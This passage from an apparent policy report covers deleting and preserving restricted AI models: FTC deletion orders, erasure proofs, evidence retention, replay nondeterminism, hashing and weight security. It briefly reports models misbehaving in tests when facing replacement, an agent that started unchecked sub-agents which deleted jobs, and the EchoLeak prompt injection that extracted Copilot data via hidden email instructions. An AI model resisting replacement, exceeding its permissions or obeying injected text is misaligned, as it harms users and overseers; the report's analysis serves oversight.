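For each deletion, the company had to send the FTC a written statement, sworn under penalty of perjury, confirming it. The company also had to keep records showing that it had complied and produce them within ten days of a request. The order did not require a technical test or an outside examiner.

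The result is public because the FTC agreed to release the company's compliance report after the World Privacy Forum's *FTC agrees to make compliance report public in face recognition-related case* campaign. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, answered the deletion requirement in one sentence, writing that it had submitted its statements on time and that they confirmed it had deleted what the order covered. The sentence does not give the number of models, where the copies had been, or how staff erased them. Elsewhere in the report, the company wrote that the facial recognition it was still selling had not been trained on Ever users' data, but a reader of the report cannot check either claim.

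A sworn statement has some value as evidence, because an executive who signs a false one risks prosecution, and an engineer might later reveal that a backup survived. But an honest executive can be wrong if nobody has told them about a copy on an old research server.

The FTC used similar terms in 2022 against WW, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo, which had marketed a weight-management service to children as young as eight. The companies agreed to pay $1.5 million, according to the Justice Department. *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022) reports that they also had 90 days to destroy any models developed wholly or partly with the children's data. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022) notes that the proof was again a sworn statement.

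The education company Edmodo accepted a similar remedy, as did the pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. The Rite Aid settlement of December 2023 extended the remedy to a complaint about how a company used its system, and not only about where its data came from. Rite Aid had to delete the photos and videos within 45 days, along with any models derived from them. Within 60 days, it also had to identify outside parties that had received the images and tell them to delete their copies, according to HIPAA Journal. Its chief executive had to certify compliance every year, according to an FTC announcement.

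Gesser, Rubin and Gressel, lawyers who advise companies, explain that a company subject to the remedy can lose a model it spent years and millions of dollars building, or several models if the same improperly obtained dataset went into each. They also point out that the FTC can often obtain terms in a settlement that a court might not grant. The orders described here were settlements, so they don't show whether a court would impose the remedy if a company contested it.

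### The agency's retreat in 2026

On 30 March 2026, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that deletions of data and algorithms "are viewed as the more extreme measures", although all options remained available. Hughes and Whitford (2026) reported the remark in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* and noted that a settlement with the dating site OkCupid, released that day, required no deletion. A $10 million settlement with Disney over children's privacy hadn't required any either.

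In 2014, the AI company Clarifai received almost three million photos of OkCupid users without the users' knowledge. PetaPixel's *AI Facial Recognition Firm Deletes Millions of OkCupid User Photos* (2026), drawing on a Reuters report, says that Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April that it had deleted the photos. Nine days later, it told the office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress, that it had also deleted any models trained on them. On that account, the certification to the FTC covered only the photos. Clarifai did not disclose how long it had used the models, and The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* says that nobody knows whether derived models survive elsewhere.

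The FTC has not abandoned deletion. In June 2026 it finalised an order against Illuminate Education, a school software company, according to EPIC's *Privacy Daily* (2026). Alston & Bird say the order sets a 90-day deadline for deleting data. The agency has therefore retreated more clearly from deleting models than from deleting the personal data used to build them.

### What a proof of erasure can show

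Computer scientists have developed a stronger kind of evidence than a sworn statement, at least for a single machine. In a proof of secure erasure, an inspector's computer (the verifier) checks that another device has overwritten its own memory. Perito and Tsudik proposed the first software-only version in 2010. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a variant that works as follows:

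1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the device's memory.
2. The device stores the data, overwriting whatever was there.
3. The verifier asks for randomly chosen blocks of the data and times each reply.
4. It accepts the proof if every reply is correct and arrives quickly enough.

The method works because random data can't be compressed. A device that secretly keeps some old files has no room for part of the new data, and fails if the verifier asks for a missing block. If it holds back a tenth of its memory, it has a 90% chance of answering each question correctly, so it passes 71 questions with probability 0.9^71, or about 1 in 1,800. If it holds back only 1%, it passes with probability 0.99^71, or about half the time. On a server with eight terabytes of storage, that 1% would be 80 gigabytes, enough for a model with 40 billion weights at two bytes each.

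A dishonest device could also pass the questions to a second machine that stores the random data for it. Earlier methods prevented this by cutting off all outside communication, for instance by putting the device in a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Bursuc and colleagues instead time the answers. If the second machine is far away, its answers arrive too late, so the device has to store the data itself.

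The technology is far from ready for AI data centres. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2025) tested seven methods on small devices with at most 440 kilobytes of memory, and found that slow devices took several seconds. A model with a trillion weights needs over four million times as much space. The methods are also designed to remove malicious software, not to stop forensic experts from recovering traces of old data from the hardware.

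Even a perfect proof would cover only the machine tested. It would not show that the machine had ever held the restricted model, or that the company had no other copy in a backup, at a cloud supplier or on an employee's drive. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a related technique that lets a device prove it applied an approved unlearning procedure without revealing its weights. The paper leaves secure deletion of the earlier model out of scope because an archived copy may remain on the device. To show that a model is gone, a company would need proofs for every machine that held it, and an inspector would need a way to search for machines the company had not listed. If the company has published the weights, no test of its own machines can show that every copy is gone.

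### Keeping one copy for a limited time

An authority has options between leaving a company with a working model and destroying every copy. The table compares three, each of which depends on the company deleting its other copies.

| Middle course | Later re-examination | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The company keeps a sealed copy, which nobody may open without permission | Possible while the company survives and cooperates | The company controls the file and has the most to gain from using it |
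| An independent third party holds the only copy | Possible even if the company closes | The holder becomes a target for thieves and needs money and expertise |
| Someone holds a copy until a fixed date, then deletes it | Possible until that date | The date may arrive before the dispute ends |

Sealing a model's weights does not by itself count as deleting them. The FTC has warned companies that promise permanent deletion that making information inaccessible to consumers is not enough if they keep it on their own systems. Having a third party hold the weights better addresses the objection about profit, because the company can't quietly return the model to service. A fixed end date for storage gives some assurance to people whose data went into the model, but the date may come while the case is still open, as with the Grok retention order.

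The Everalbum order solves that problem by requiring deletion once the legal obligation to keep the material ends. The company could keep anything that another law, a court or a government agency required it to keep, including evidence for a lawsuit. Its sworn statement had to describe this material and name the obligation to keep it. Within 30 days after that obligation ended, the company had to confirm in another sworn statement that it had deleted the material.

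A duty to preserve a model takes priority over an order to delete it, but only for what the duty covers and only while it lasts. Suppose the FTC orders a company on 1 March 2027 to delete a model within 90 days, while a copyright lawsuit requires the company to preserve it. By 30 May, the company deletes every copy except the one the lawsuit requires, and reports that copy to the FTC. If the lawsuit ends on 10 September 2028, the company has until 10 October to delete the last copy and swear that it has done so.

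Without such a clause, the company should ask the court and the regulator to settle the conflict before the deadline, because it can remedy a late deletion but not a premature one. The exception is a model so dangerous that its theft would cause more harm than the loss of evidence. For most restricted models, having an independent holder keep one copy and delete it when the last preservation duty ends would meet more of the objections on both sides than either extreme. How well this works depends on how securely the holder stores the copy. The Everalbum order did not provide for an independent holder.

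### Voluntary promises to keep retired models

Some weights will be kept even if no order requires it. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) to keep the weights of all its publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It gave four reasons: some users value particular models, researchers can learn from old ones, some models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement, and models might have interests that matter morally. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

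Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights does not guarantee continued access to the models. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to paying users. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, it declined to promise the same access for every model.

Fable 5 was a publicly released model, so the promise covered its weights during the June 2026 restriction, although no published order did. The promise did not cover the classifiers or the user logs. Anthropic also did not state an exception for a model that a regulator orders it to delete, or for one too dangerous to store, which is the case that worries Häggström. A binding deletion order would presumably override the promise, since a public promise doesn't release a company from a legal duty.

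## What must be kept to reconstruct what a model did

A stored copy of the weights lets an investigator run the model again, but the instructions, settings and software that a company uses with its model also affect the answers. To reconstruct the product that people used, the investigator also needs a record of all of these as they stood at the time of the incident.

### Why the weights are not enough

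In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March it had lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model works on a problem before answering. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept erasing the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had sat idle for more than an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede the user's text) telling the model to keep its replies short, and a later test showed a 3% drop in performance. These changes did not affect customers who used the same models through the API, and an examination of the weights alone would not have revealed them.

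A language model's output depends on at least the following, besides the weights and the user's request:

- the system prompt and default settings, such as reasoning effort
- any documents that the software looks up and adds to the request
- the sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token (a word or part of a word) from the probabilities that the model computes
- the version of the serving software and the type of chip it runs on
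- the routing rules that send a request to one group of machines or another
- the filters that inspect requests and answers
- the tools the model can use, such as a browser or a payment system, and what they return

Records of how each request was routed are easy to overlook because users never see the routing. From 5 August 2025, Anthropic's software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts, and the answers got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the fault affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first and 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. If the logs had recorded only the name "Sonnet 4", an investigator could not have told the misrouted requests from the others.

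### Which evidence disappears first

Computer crime investigators follow an order of volatility, which means they first collect the evidence that will disappear soonest. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) proposes such an order for AI systems.

| | Evidence | How long it lasts | What an investigator needs to obtain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accelerator memory: the AI chips' intermediate results | Until the next computation overwrites it, often within one request | Capture tools installed before the incident, which rarely work today |
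| 2 | The assembled context window: everything the model received, including the system prompt and retrieved documents | Until the request ends | A serving system that logs it |
| 3 | Network traffic and tool calls in transit | Until delivery | A recording already running |
| 4 | Main memory of the computer that runs the serving or agent software | While the software runs | Ordinary memory forensics, though few tools can interpret agent software |
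| 5 | Logs of requests, answers and routing | Until the company deletes them | Logging switched on |
| 6 | The store of documents that the system searches | Until someone edits it | A dated snapshot |
| 7 | Records of an agent's actions, and its saved memory | Depends on the agent software | Software that records them |
| 8 | Weights and checkpoints | Stable | Cooperation from whoever holds them |
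| 9 | Training data and records of the training process | The most stable | Cooperation from the original developer |

The same paper's wider inventory also includes training logs, training settings and the configuration that directs requests and tools. Configuration deserves early attention because it can change quickly. Anthropic made its three changes to Claude Code in about six weeks.

The ranking is a rule of thumb. For example, a document store that staff edit every hour changes sooner than a log kept for 30 days, even though the store ranks as more durable. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call their method a first scaffold, and nobody has yet tested it across many real investigations. The ranking still shows how little an order can preserve after the event. If a regulator writes to a company a week after a harmful answer, everything in the first three rows is gone unless the company had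 already chosen to record it.

### Who can reach the evidence

Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish three levels of access. An investigator with black-box access can observe only the model's inputs, outputs and other external behaviour. Grey-box access adds logs, prompts, document stores and other deployment records. White-box access adds the weights, the training data and the records of how the developer produced the model.

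They illustrate the difference with an imagined case. A financial advice firm uses an AI agent built on another company's model. Over several weeks the agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then carries out a transaction nobody authorised. The cause could be malicious examples in the training data, a corrupted document in the firm's store, a prompt injection (instructions hidden in text the agent reads), an update to the model, or a weak check on the payment tool.

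The firm has grey-box access. It freezes its document store and compares its prompts, logs and tool records. It finds that the suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour by itself, and that the checks on transactions ran as configured. From this, the firm can draw a conclusion with medium confidence about what happened during deployment, but it cannot look inside the model.

The model's provider has white-box access. It preserves the weights and training data and links the behaviour to malicious training examples, a finding the paper treats as high-confidence. The regulator starts with transcripts and provider-reported version numbers, then learns that the provider has updated the model. The regulator can show a harmful pattern with a surrogate, a substitute model built to imitate the original, but its conclusion has low confidence because it cannot tell whether the original model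 or its input text caused the pattern.

The evidence that lasts longest and best explains why a model behaved as it did is often the hardest for outsiders to obtain. A retention order should cover durable evidence such as weights as well as logs, because a company can delete weights at any moment. A regulator under time pressure may secure the logs first and leave the weights for later, since weights do not decay.

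The three confidence ratings come from an invented case, and they measure access to evidence, not honesty. The provider has the best evidence but also a strong interest in the result. Dehghantanha and Homayoun warn that methods for tracing a large model's behaviour to its training data are often approximate and hard to reproduce independently, so if a provider reported that the firm's documents had caused the harm, neither the firm nor the regulator could fully check that claim.

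Anthropic provided the public version of Fable 5 without an intermediary firm, so it held both the white-box and the grey-box evidence. Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a verifiable, dated link between an output and the exact version and settings that produced it, so that outsiders can at least know which model they are examining.

Sometimes the user has records that the model's developer lacks. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, studied OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that people install on their own computers. They copied the disk before and after each action and compared the copies to see which files had changed. They found the richest evidence in the session transcripts, which hold the conversation, the model's recorded reasoning and its tool calls. These files are in a hidden folder on the user's computer,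 so an order addressed to the model's developer would not preserve them.

Such records can support an investigation without the developer's help. According to InfoQ (2026), Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls during the Claude Code complaints, and found that Claude had shifted from studying code before changing it towards editing first. InfoQ judged that the symptoms closely matched Anthropic's later account, which did not confirm every claim. The files were enough to detect the change in behaviour, but only Anthropic could identify its three causes.

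### Ordinary documents and linked records

An investigator can begin with evidence other than the model itself. *FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the files and traces that an AI system leaves in seven stages of its life: governance and quality assurance, data acquisition, data preparation, model development, integration into a product, deployment, and use. It also examines whether existing forensic methods can analyse each kind of evidence.

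Established methods can help determine what actions an AI system took, who was responsible for a failure, when abnormal behaviour first appeared, and whether someone replaced the model during deployment. Investigators need new methods to establish what a model is capable of, or which user input led to a particular action. Staeves and colleagues therefore advise starting with policies, test results, audit reports and version histories, and often examining the model itself only as a last resort.

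They tested the catalogue on the US National Transportation Safety Board's files about an Uber self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. They identified 30 pieces of AI-related evidence. Most were policies, procedures and similar documents, on subjects such as operator training and how to switch the automated system on and off. Far fewer were sensor readings or the system's classifications of the pedestrian. One crash is not enough to establish that the catalogue is complete, and a car is a very different system from a chatbot.

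This advice does not make it safe to delete the weights. Staeves and colleagues describe the difficulty of explaining a model's behaviour from its internal workings, not the difficulty of running it to test its answers. Better methods may also be developed while a case is open, but they can't be used if the company has deleted the weights.

Their catalogue does not cover taking a model out of service, and this gap matters for a model that has been withdrawn. They note that this stage produces deletion logs, records of expired backups and certificates of destruction, but they leave these documents for future work because such documents raise questions about deliberate concealment.

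A different proposal separates what a company should report straight away from what it should keep in case someone asks. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, would put the exact model and system version, non-sensitive settings and basic information about the tools in the incident report, along with redacted logs. The developer would retain three fuller sets of material:

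- activity logs, meaning the inputs and outputs of the model and of every component around it, including filters
- system documentation, with a log of what changed in each version, and secure access to the system for investigators
- details of how the agent used each tool, including errors and the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart

They apply this to EchoLeak, a flaw that let an attacker extract confidential data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories described the attack, but not how the software processed the email or why its defences failed. To learn this and judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and the change log for the defences.

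Ezell and colleagues would let companies keep complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation requires it, with longer periods for risky uses such as financial decisions. They acknowledge that fuller investigation may be impossible when a customer has zero data retention.

Keeping many logs does not help much if nobody can connect their entries. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) planted failures in simulated agent systems and tried to investigate them with different kinds of records. In one scenario, a search of plain text logs for safety checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. The researchers could not reconstruct the chain of events from those logs because nothing linked one entry to the next. Records with separate fields and links avoided the false matches.

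*Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026) argues that someone investigating an automated transfer may correctly guess which earlier record supplied the account number, but cannot prove it unless the company kept the identifiers that link that record to the record of the transfer. A company that strips out these identifiers to save space when exporting its logs for a regulator may therefore destroy the most useful part of the logs.

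### Why a faithful replay can still differ

Even if a company has preserved everything, an investigator who sends the original request to the original model may get a different answer. One reason is that the software usually chooses tokens partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how far it departs from the most probable token. At temperature zero, it always chooses the most probable token, so the answer should be the same every time.

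In practice, a model often gives different answers to the same request, even at temperature zero. In Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, researchers sent an open-weight model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

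The cause is rounding. A computer stores numbers with limited precision, so the order in which it adds them can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. The differences are usually tiny, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, they can change which one the model picks, and every later token is then computed from different text.

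So an answer can depend on how busy the server was. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy* (2026) describes this as still a problem in late 2026. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared results across 12 runtime configurations and adds that users often cannot control the hardware.

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by making the chip add numbers in the same order every time. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers matched. In a speed test on a smaller model, the change increased the time for the same workload from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports cutting the slowdown to about 34%. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) concludes that exact reproducibility is an engineering problem rather than a fundamental limit.

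But such a method works only if the company was already using it when the incident happened. If investigators turn it on afterwards, their replays will match one another but may differ from the original answer.

Agents are harder still to replay because their surroundings change. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, explain that fixing the random seed, the number that determines a sequence of random choices, does not stop a web page or database from changing. One different token can also lead an agent to call a different tool. They recommend replaying recorded tool results, but this works only while the agent repeats its original actions, because a new search has no recorded result.

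A failed replay is weak evidence that the company is innocent. Suppose "New York City" had been the harmful answer, and replays produced it at the same rate of eight in 1,000. An investigator who repeated the request 100 times would have about a 45% chance (0.992^100) of never seeing it. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 373 replays.

A successful replay shows that the model can produce the harmful answer under those conditions, but logs are needed to establish that it did so on the day. A careful report would give the number of replays, the share that produced the harmful answer, and any setting that differed from the original. Even a developer with full access may be unable to reproduce a fault. During the faults of August 2025, Anthropic suspected that a compiler bug had affected Sonnet 4, could not reproduce it there after extensive investigation, and reversed the related change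 as a precaution.

### What the files cost to store

The following figures are for a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (weights) and a service that handles a billion requests a day, with 4 kilobytes of text in each request and its answer.

| Material | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 trillion × 2 bytes | 2 TB |
| Checkpoint that can resume training | 1 trillion × about 12 bytes | 12 TB |
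| Logs for one day | 1 billion × 4 KB | 4 TB |
| Logs for 18 days | 18 × 4 TB | 72 TB |
| Logs for one year | 365 × 4 TB | 1,460 TB |

A resumable checkpoint is larger because it also contains the optimizer state, the running values that the training algorithm keeps for each weight. SNIA (2026), a data storage industry association, also lists the state of the random-number generator. The 12-byte estimate is slightly below published benchmark figures. MLCommons, an industry body that runs AI benchmarks, gives 15 TB for a model of this size, including 13.2 TB of optimizer state, while slides published by OpenSFS (2026) give 18 TB for the same benchmark.

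Because the company adds to the logs every day, they outgrow the weights in half a day and the resumable checkpoint in three days. After 18 days, the length of the controls on Fable 5, they take up 36 times as much space as the weights. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, the monthly storage cost would be $40 for the weights, $1,440 for 18 days of logs, and $29,200 for a year of logs. Agents would make the logs larger, since they read web pages and long files. If the average exchange were 40 kilobytes, 18 days of logs would fill 720 terabytes.

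These sums are small for a company that serves a billion requests a day, so storage costs are a weak reason to delete logs during a dispute. Privacy is a stronger reason, as in the ChatGPT case, but protecting it can also slow investigations. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its privacy controls had kept engineers from examining some of the exchanges they needed to find the faults.

Intermediate checkpoints are the main storage problem. MLCommons estimates that a training run on 16,000 chips should save one about every nine minutes, or 155 a day. If each is 15 TB, keeping them all would require more than 2,300 TB of additional storage a day.

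### A minimum set for a withdrawn model

A company that withdraws a model under an order may later have to answer two questions: whether the authority's reasons were sound, and whether the company obeyed. The evidence described above suggests keeping at least the following:

- one working copy of the weights of every version that users could reach in the disputed period
- the filters, system prompts, default settings and routing rules for each version, with the dates on which they changed
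- the serving software, including its compiler and libraries, and a record of the chips it ran on
- complete records of the disputed incidents, with retrieved documents, tool results and the identifiers that link them
- a random sample of other full exchanges from the same period
- a short entry for every request until the order ends, giving the time, account, model version and group of servers
- records of everyone who ran, copied or moved the weights inside the company
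- test results, audit reports, change logs and internal messages about releasing and withdrawing the model
- a record of anything the company deletes, with the date and the reason

A resumable checkpoint belongs in the set only if the dispute concerns training. Ordinary replays do not need the optimizer state.

In the storage example, a short entry might take 200 bytes, so 18 days of entries would fill 3.6 TB. Keeping one full exchange in every hundred would add 0.72 TB. With 2 TB of weights, the total would be about 6.3 TB, less than a tenth the size of the complete logs, and the company would hold far fewer private conversations.

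An investigator can tell from a short entry that a barred account reached the model, but not what the model told its user. A one-in-a-hundred sample of full exchanges would probably miss a harmful exchange that nobody reported. An authority investigating a rare fault may therefore need every full exchange for a few days. The company should also draw the sample before users delete their conversations, to avoid the bias that worried the judge in the ChatGPT case.

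When the order arrives, the company should first switch off automatic deletion, then snapshot the document stores and configuration, and then export the logs. Copying the weights can wait a few hours, as long as nobody is allowed to overwrite them.

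## Storing the files so that they are neither altered nor stolen

Once a company has copied the weights, logs and settings that an order covers, it has to protect the copies from alteration and theft. Investigators would draw conclusions from false evidence if a file were altered unnoticed, and anyone who stole the weights could run the restricted model. Storing extra copies with other parties makes alteration easier to detect and accidental loss less likely, but it also gives a thief more places to steal the weights from.

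### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A hash is a short fingerprint that a computer calculates from a file, and it changes if any part of the file changes. With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, the hash of the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. The full hash has 64 characters, whether the file holds one word or two terabytes of weights. Nobody has published a practical way to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file.

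If a company hashes a model's weights on the day of an order and gives the hash to the regulator, an expert can hash the stored file a year later and compare the two hashes to see whether the file has changed. Hashing a two-terabyte file takes about 33 minutes at a reading speed of one gigabyte a second. Nobody can rebuild the weights from the hash, so the regulator can hold it without becoming a target for thieves.

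A digital signature identifies who vouched for a file, which a hash can't do because anyone can compute one. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend hashing and signing both weights and datasets. However, a signature doesn't reliably show when the file was signed. A company could alter a log in July, set its computer's clock back to June and sign the altered version.

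To get a trusted timestamp, the company sends the file's hash, but not the file, to an independent service, which adds the time and signs the two together. EU law presumes that the date on a "qualified" timestamp, which comes from a supervised provider, is accurate. In US federal courts, Rule 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets a qualified person authenticate a digital copy through a written certification, normally based on comparing hashes, instead of testifying.

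### Checking one log record without reading the rest

If a whole day's log has only a single hash, an inspector needs the complete log to check one entry, including other people's conversations. A hash tree avoids this by hashing each record separately and then combining the hashes in pairs until only one, the root, remains.

For example, four records from 15 June might each give the number of an account that opened a restricted model: 12, 47, 31 and 58. A toy hash function is enough to show the method. It hashes a record by squaring the account number, adding 1, and keeping the remainder after dividing by 97. It combines two hashes by adding three times the first to five times the second, and again keeping the remainder after dividing by 97.

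| Step | Original log | After someone changes record 3 from 31 to 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes of the four records | 48, 76, 89, 67 | 48, 76, 73, 67 |
| Records 1 and 2 combined | 3×48 + 5×76 = 524, remainder 39 | 39 |
| Records 3 and 4 combined | 3×89 + 5×67 = 602, remainder 20 | 3×73 + 5×67 = 554, remainder 69 |
| Root | 3×39 + 5×20 = 217, remainder 23 | 3×39 + 5×69 = 462, remainder 74 |

If the regulator received the root 23 that evening, it can detect the change because the altered log's root is 74. A forger could easily find other account numbers that produce 23 with this toy function, but not with a real one.

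To check record 3, an inspector needs the record, the hash of record 4 (67) and the combined hash of records 1 and 2 (39). From these the inspector calculates 89, then 20, then 23, without seeing the other three records. In a log of a billion entries, the same check needs only 30 supplied hashes. Real systems also add a random number to each record before hashing it, because otherwise the inspector could learn record 4 by hashing every possible account number until one gave 67.

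The company has to send the root to an outside party quickly, because an engineer who can change record 3 can also rebuild the tree and present 74 as the true root. If the company sends each new root to the regulator or a timestamping service every hour, the engineer has at most an hour to alter an entry without creating a mismatch.

### Write-once storage and chain of custody

Write-once storage blocks anyone from overwriting or deleting a file before a set date. This protects the original, which detecting a change afterward would not restore. US securities regulators long required brokers to keep electronic records in this form, and since a rule change in 2022 they have also accepted systems that record every alteration.

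A lock that expired on 31 December 2026, as the Grok retention order does, would release the files while the investigation was still open. A lock that lasted too long could make the company miss a deletion deadline. Encrypting the files before locking them helps with this, since the company can destroy the key to make the locked data unreadable.

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence, when, and what they did to it. An entry might record that one engineer copied the weights to a numbered drive at 18:40 on 12 June while another watched. It would also include the file's hash and the number on the drive's seal. Each later holder signs for the drive and checks the seal and the hash.

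Gaps in this history matter more for weights than for most evidence. Suppose a courier can't account for six hours of a drive's journey. A matching hash would show that nobody altered the file, which would settle most doubts about an ordinary accounting record, but it wouldn't show whether someone copied the weights during those hours. The custodian can worry much less if the drive was encrypted and the key travelled separately.

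For records that keep changing, such as document stores, the custody record should also give the exact time of each snapshot, so that an investigator can tell whether a document was present before or after a harmful answer.

### The right file, and all of the files

A matching hash shows that a file has not changed since it was hashed, but not that the company hashed the right file. A company under investigation could preserve a milder version of its model, with a valid signature, timestamp and custody record. An expert could test for this by replaying logged requests and comparing the answers, but answers vary between runs, so a small difference between two versions might go unnoticed. A better safeguard would be for companies to timestamp the hash of every version on the day of its release, before anyone has a reason to swap it.

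A mismatch does not prove tampering either. Converting the weights from two bytes each to one byte to save memory changes the hash completely, although the model behaves almost as before. When the hashes differ, it can help to use fingerprinting methods that researchers have developed to compare the models themselves and judge whether one derives from another.

A hash also cannot reveal what the company never recorded. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the company's document of that name, describes such a gap at Anthropic. From May 2025 to April 2026, people hired by suppliers to rate Claude's answers used it without the classifiers that block dangerous biology requests. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million of these exchanges. The setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off the log of what they would have flagged.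 A hash tree over that log would have passed every check, because nobody had altered the log.

Anthropic later searched the transcripts it still had and found no evidence of worrying misuse. The search was possible only because a second set of records existed. An inspector can also use a second set of records to look for omissions, for instance by comparing the number of requests in the serving log with the number in the billing system. This comparison won't reveal requests that both systems missed.

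### Tying an answer to the model that produced it

An investigator can re-examine a seized disk as often as necessary, but one who has only a user's transcript of a chatbot's answer has to assume that the version available today gave that answer. Dehghantanha and Homayoun point out that the investigator usually cannot verify this.

Model version attestation, the dated link they call for between an output and the version that produced it, would replace the assumption with a check. One way to build it would be as follows:

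1. When a server starts, a security chip hashes the weights, settings and software that the server loads.
2. For each answer, the server combines those hashes with the time and with hashes of the request, any retrieved documents and the answer.
3. The chip signs the result with a key that the company's staff cannot extract.
4. The user receives the signed result as a receipt.

An investigator could then compare the weights' hash on the receipt with the hash of the stored copy. If they matched, the company would have preserved the right file.

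Parts of this exist. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting advanced models from hostile states, calls for AI chips that sign measurements taken at start-up, so that a distant party can verify their configuration without trusting the rest of the computer. These signatures cover only the state of the machine and would have to be extended to each answer. Current products also do not meet the draft standard. Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on a separate processor to verify code, and the security guarantees of commercial chips exclude physical attacks. A company that runs its own servers has physical access to them, so a regulator could not rely on those guarantees against the company itself.

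Dehghantanha and Homayoun note that the EU's AI Act suggests a need for attestation but does not define it. Even a complete attestation system would cover only the machines that used it. A receipt would prove that a particular server produced an answer on 15 June, but not that every other server had stopped running the model.

### Who might take or lose a stored model

Withdrawing a model can increase the incentive to steal its weights. According to the August 2026 risk report, this incentive rises as a company restricts legitimate access to a model's abilities, for example through stricter customer checks. A restriction order can end all legitimate access at once.

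Outsiders can attack in many ways. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* summarises a report by the research organisation RAND that distinguishes 38 kinds of attack. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists some of them, including extortion, bribery, planting a job candidate, compromising a supplier and armed break-in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft up to December 2025. This is only mildly reassuring, because a careful thief copies the weights and leaves the original in place, and a victim may not report the theft.

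Insiders and suppliers may be able to misuse a model without stealing its weights. In April 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw to obtain an access key that let them use several models, including Mythos Preview, which was reachable for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning of it, and nobody reached the weights. The company that stores a withdrawn model could also misuse it, by secretly running it for research or using its answers to train a successor.

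Files can also disappear by accident. In another incident in the same report, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents without permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes this was a mistake but cannot confirm it from monitoring records because it did not log the employee's AI use. An agent with the same freedom in an archive could erase evidence.

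Finally, a copy held by a regulator can be stolen, and the regulator's computers may be no harder to break into than the company's. In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management disclosed that hackers had stolen the records of 21.5 million people, mostly from background checks for government work.

### Protecting a copy that nobody needs to use

A stored copy is easier to protect than a model in service because nobody needs to access it within milliseconds. The custodian can encrypt the weights, write them to drives, disconnect the drives from every network, and lock them in two separate buildings.

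Once the files are encrypted, protecting them mostly means protecting the key. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, so a spy could photograph it or write it on a card. The custodian can keep it in a hardware security module, a device that decrypts data on request but does not release the key. An intruder who takes over the attached computer might still use the module to decrypt the files, so it should decrypt them only after two people approve.

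In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described a similar rule for its live systems, under which a second employee must approve requests for access to weights. Staff log in with physical security keys, people with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour, and technical controls prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside the company's protected area. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues is stricter and requires two authorised people to be present at all times in rooms where staff work with protected models.

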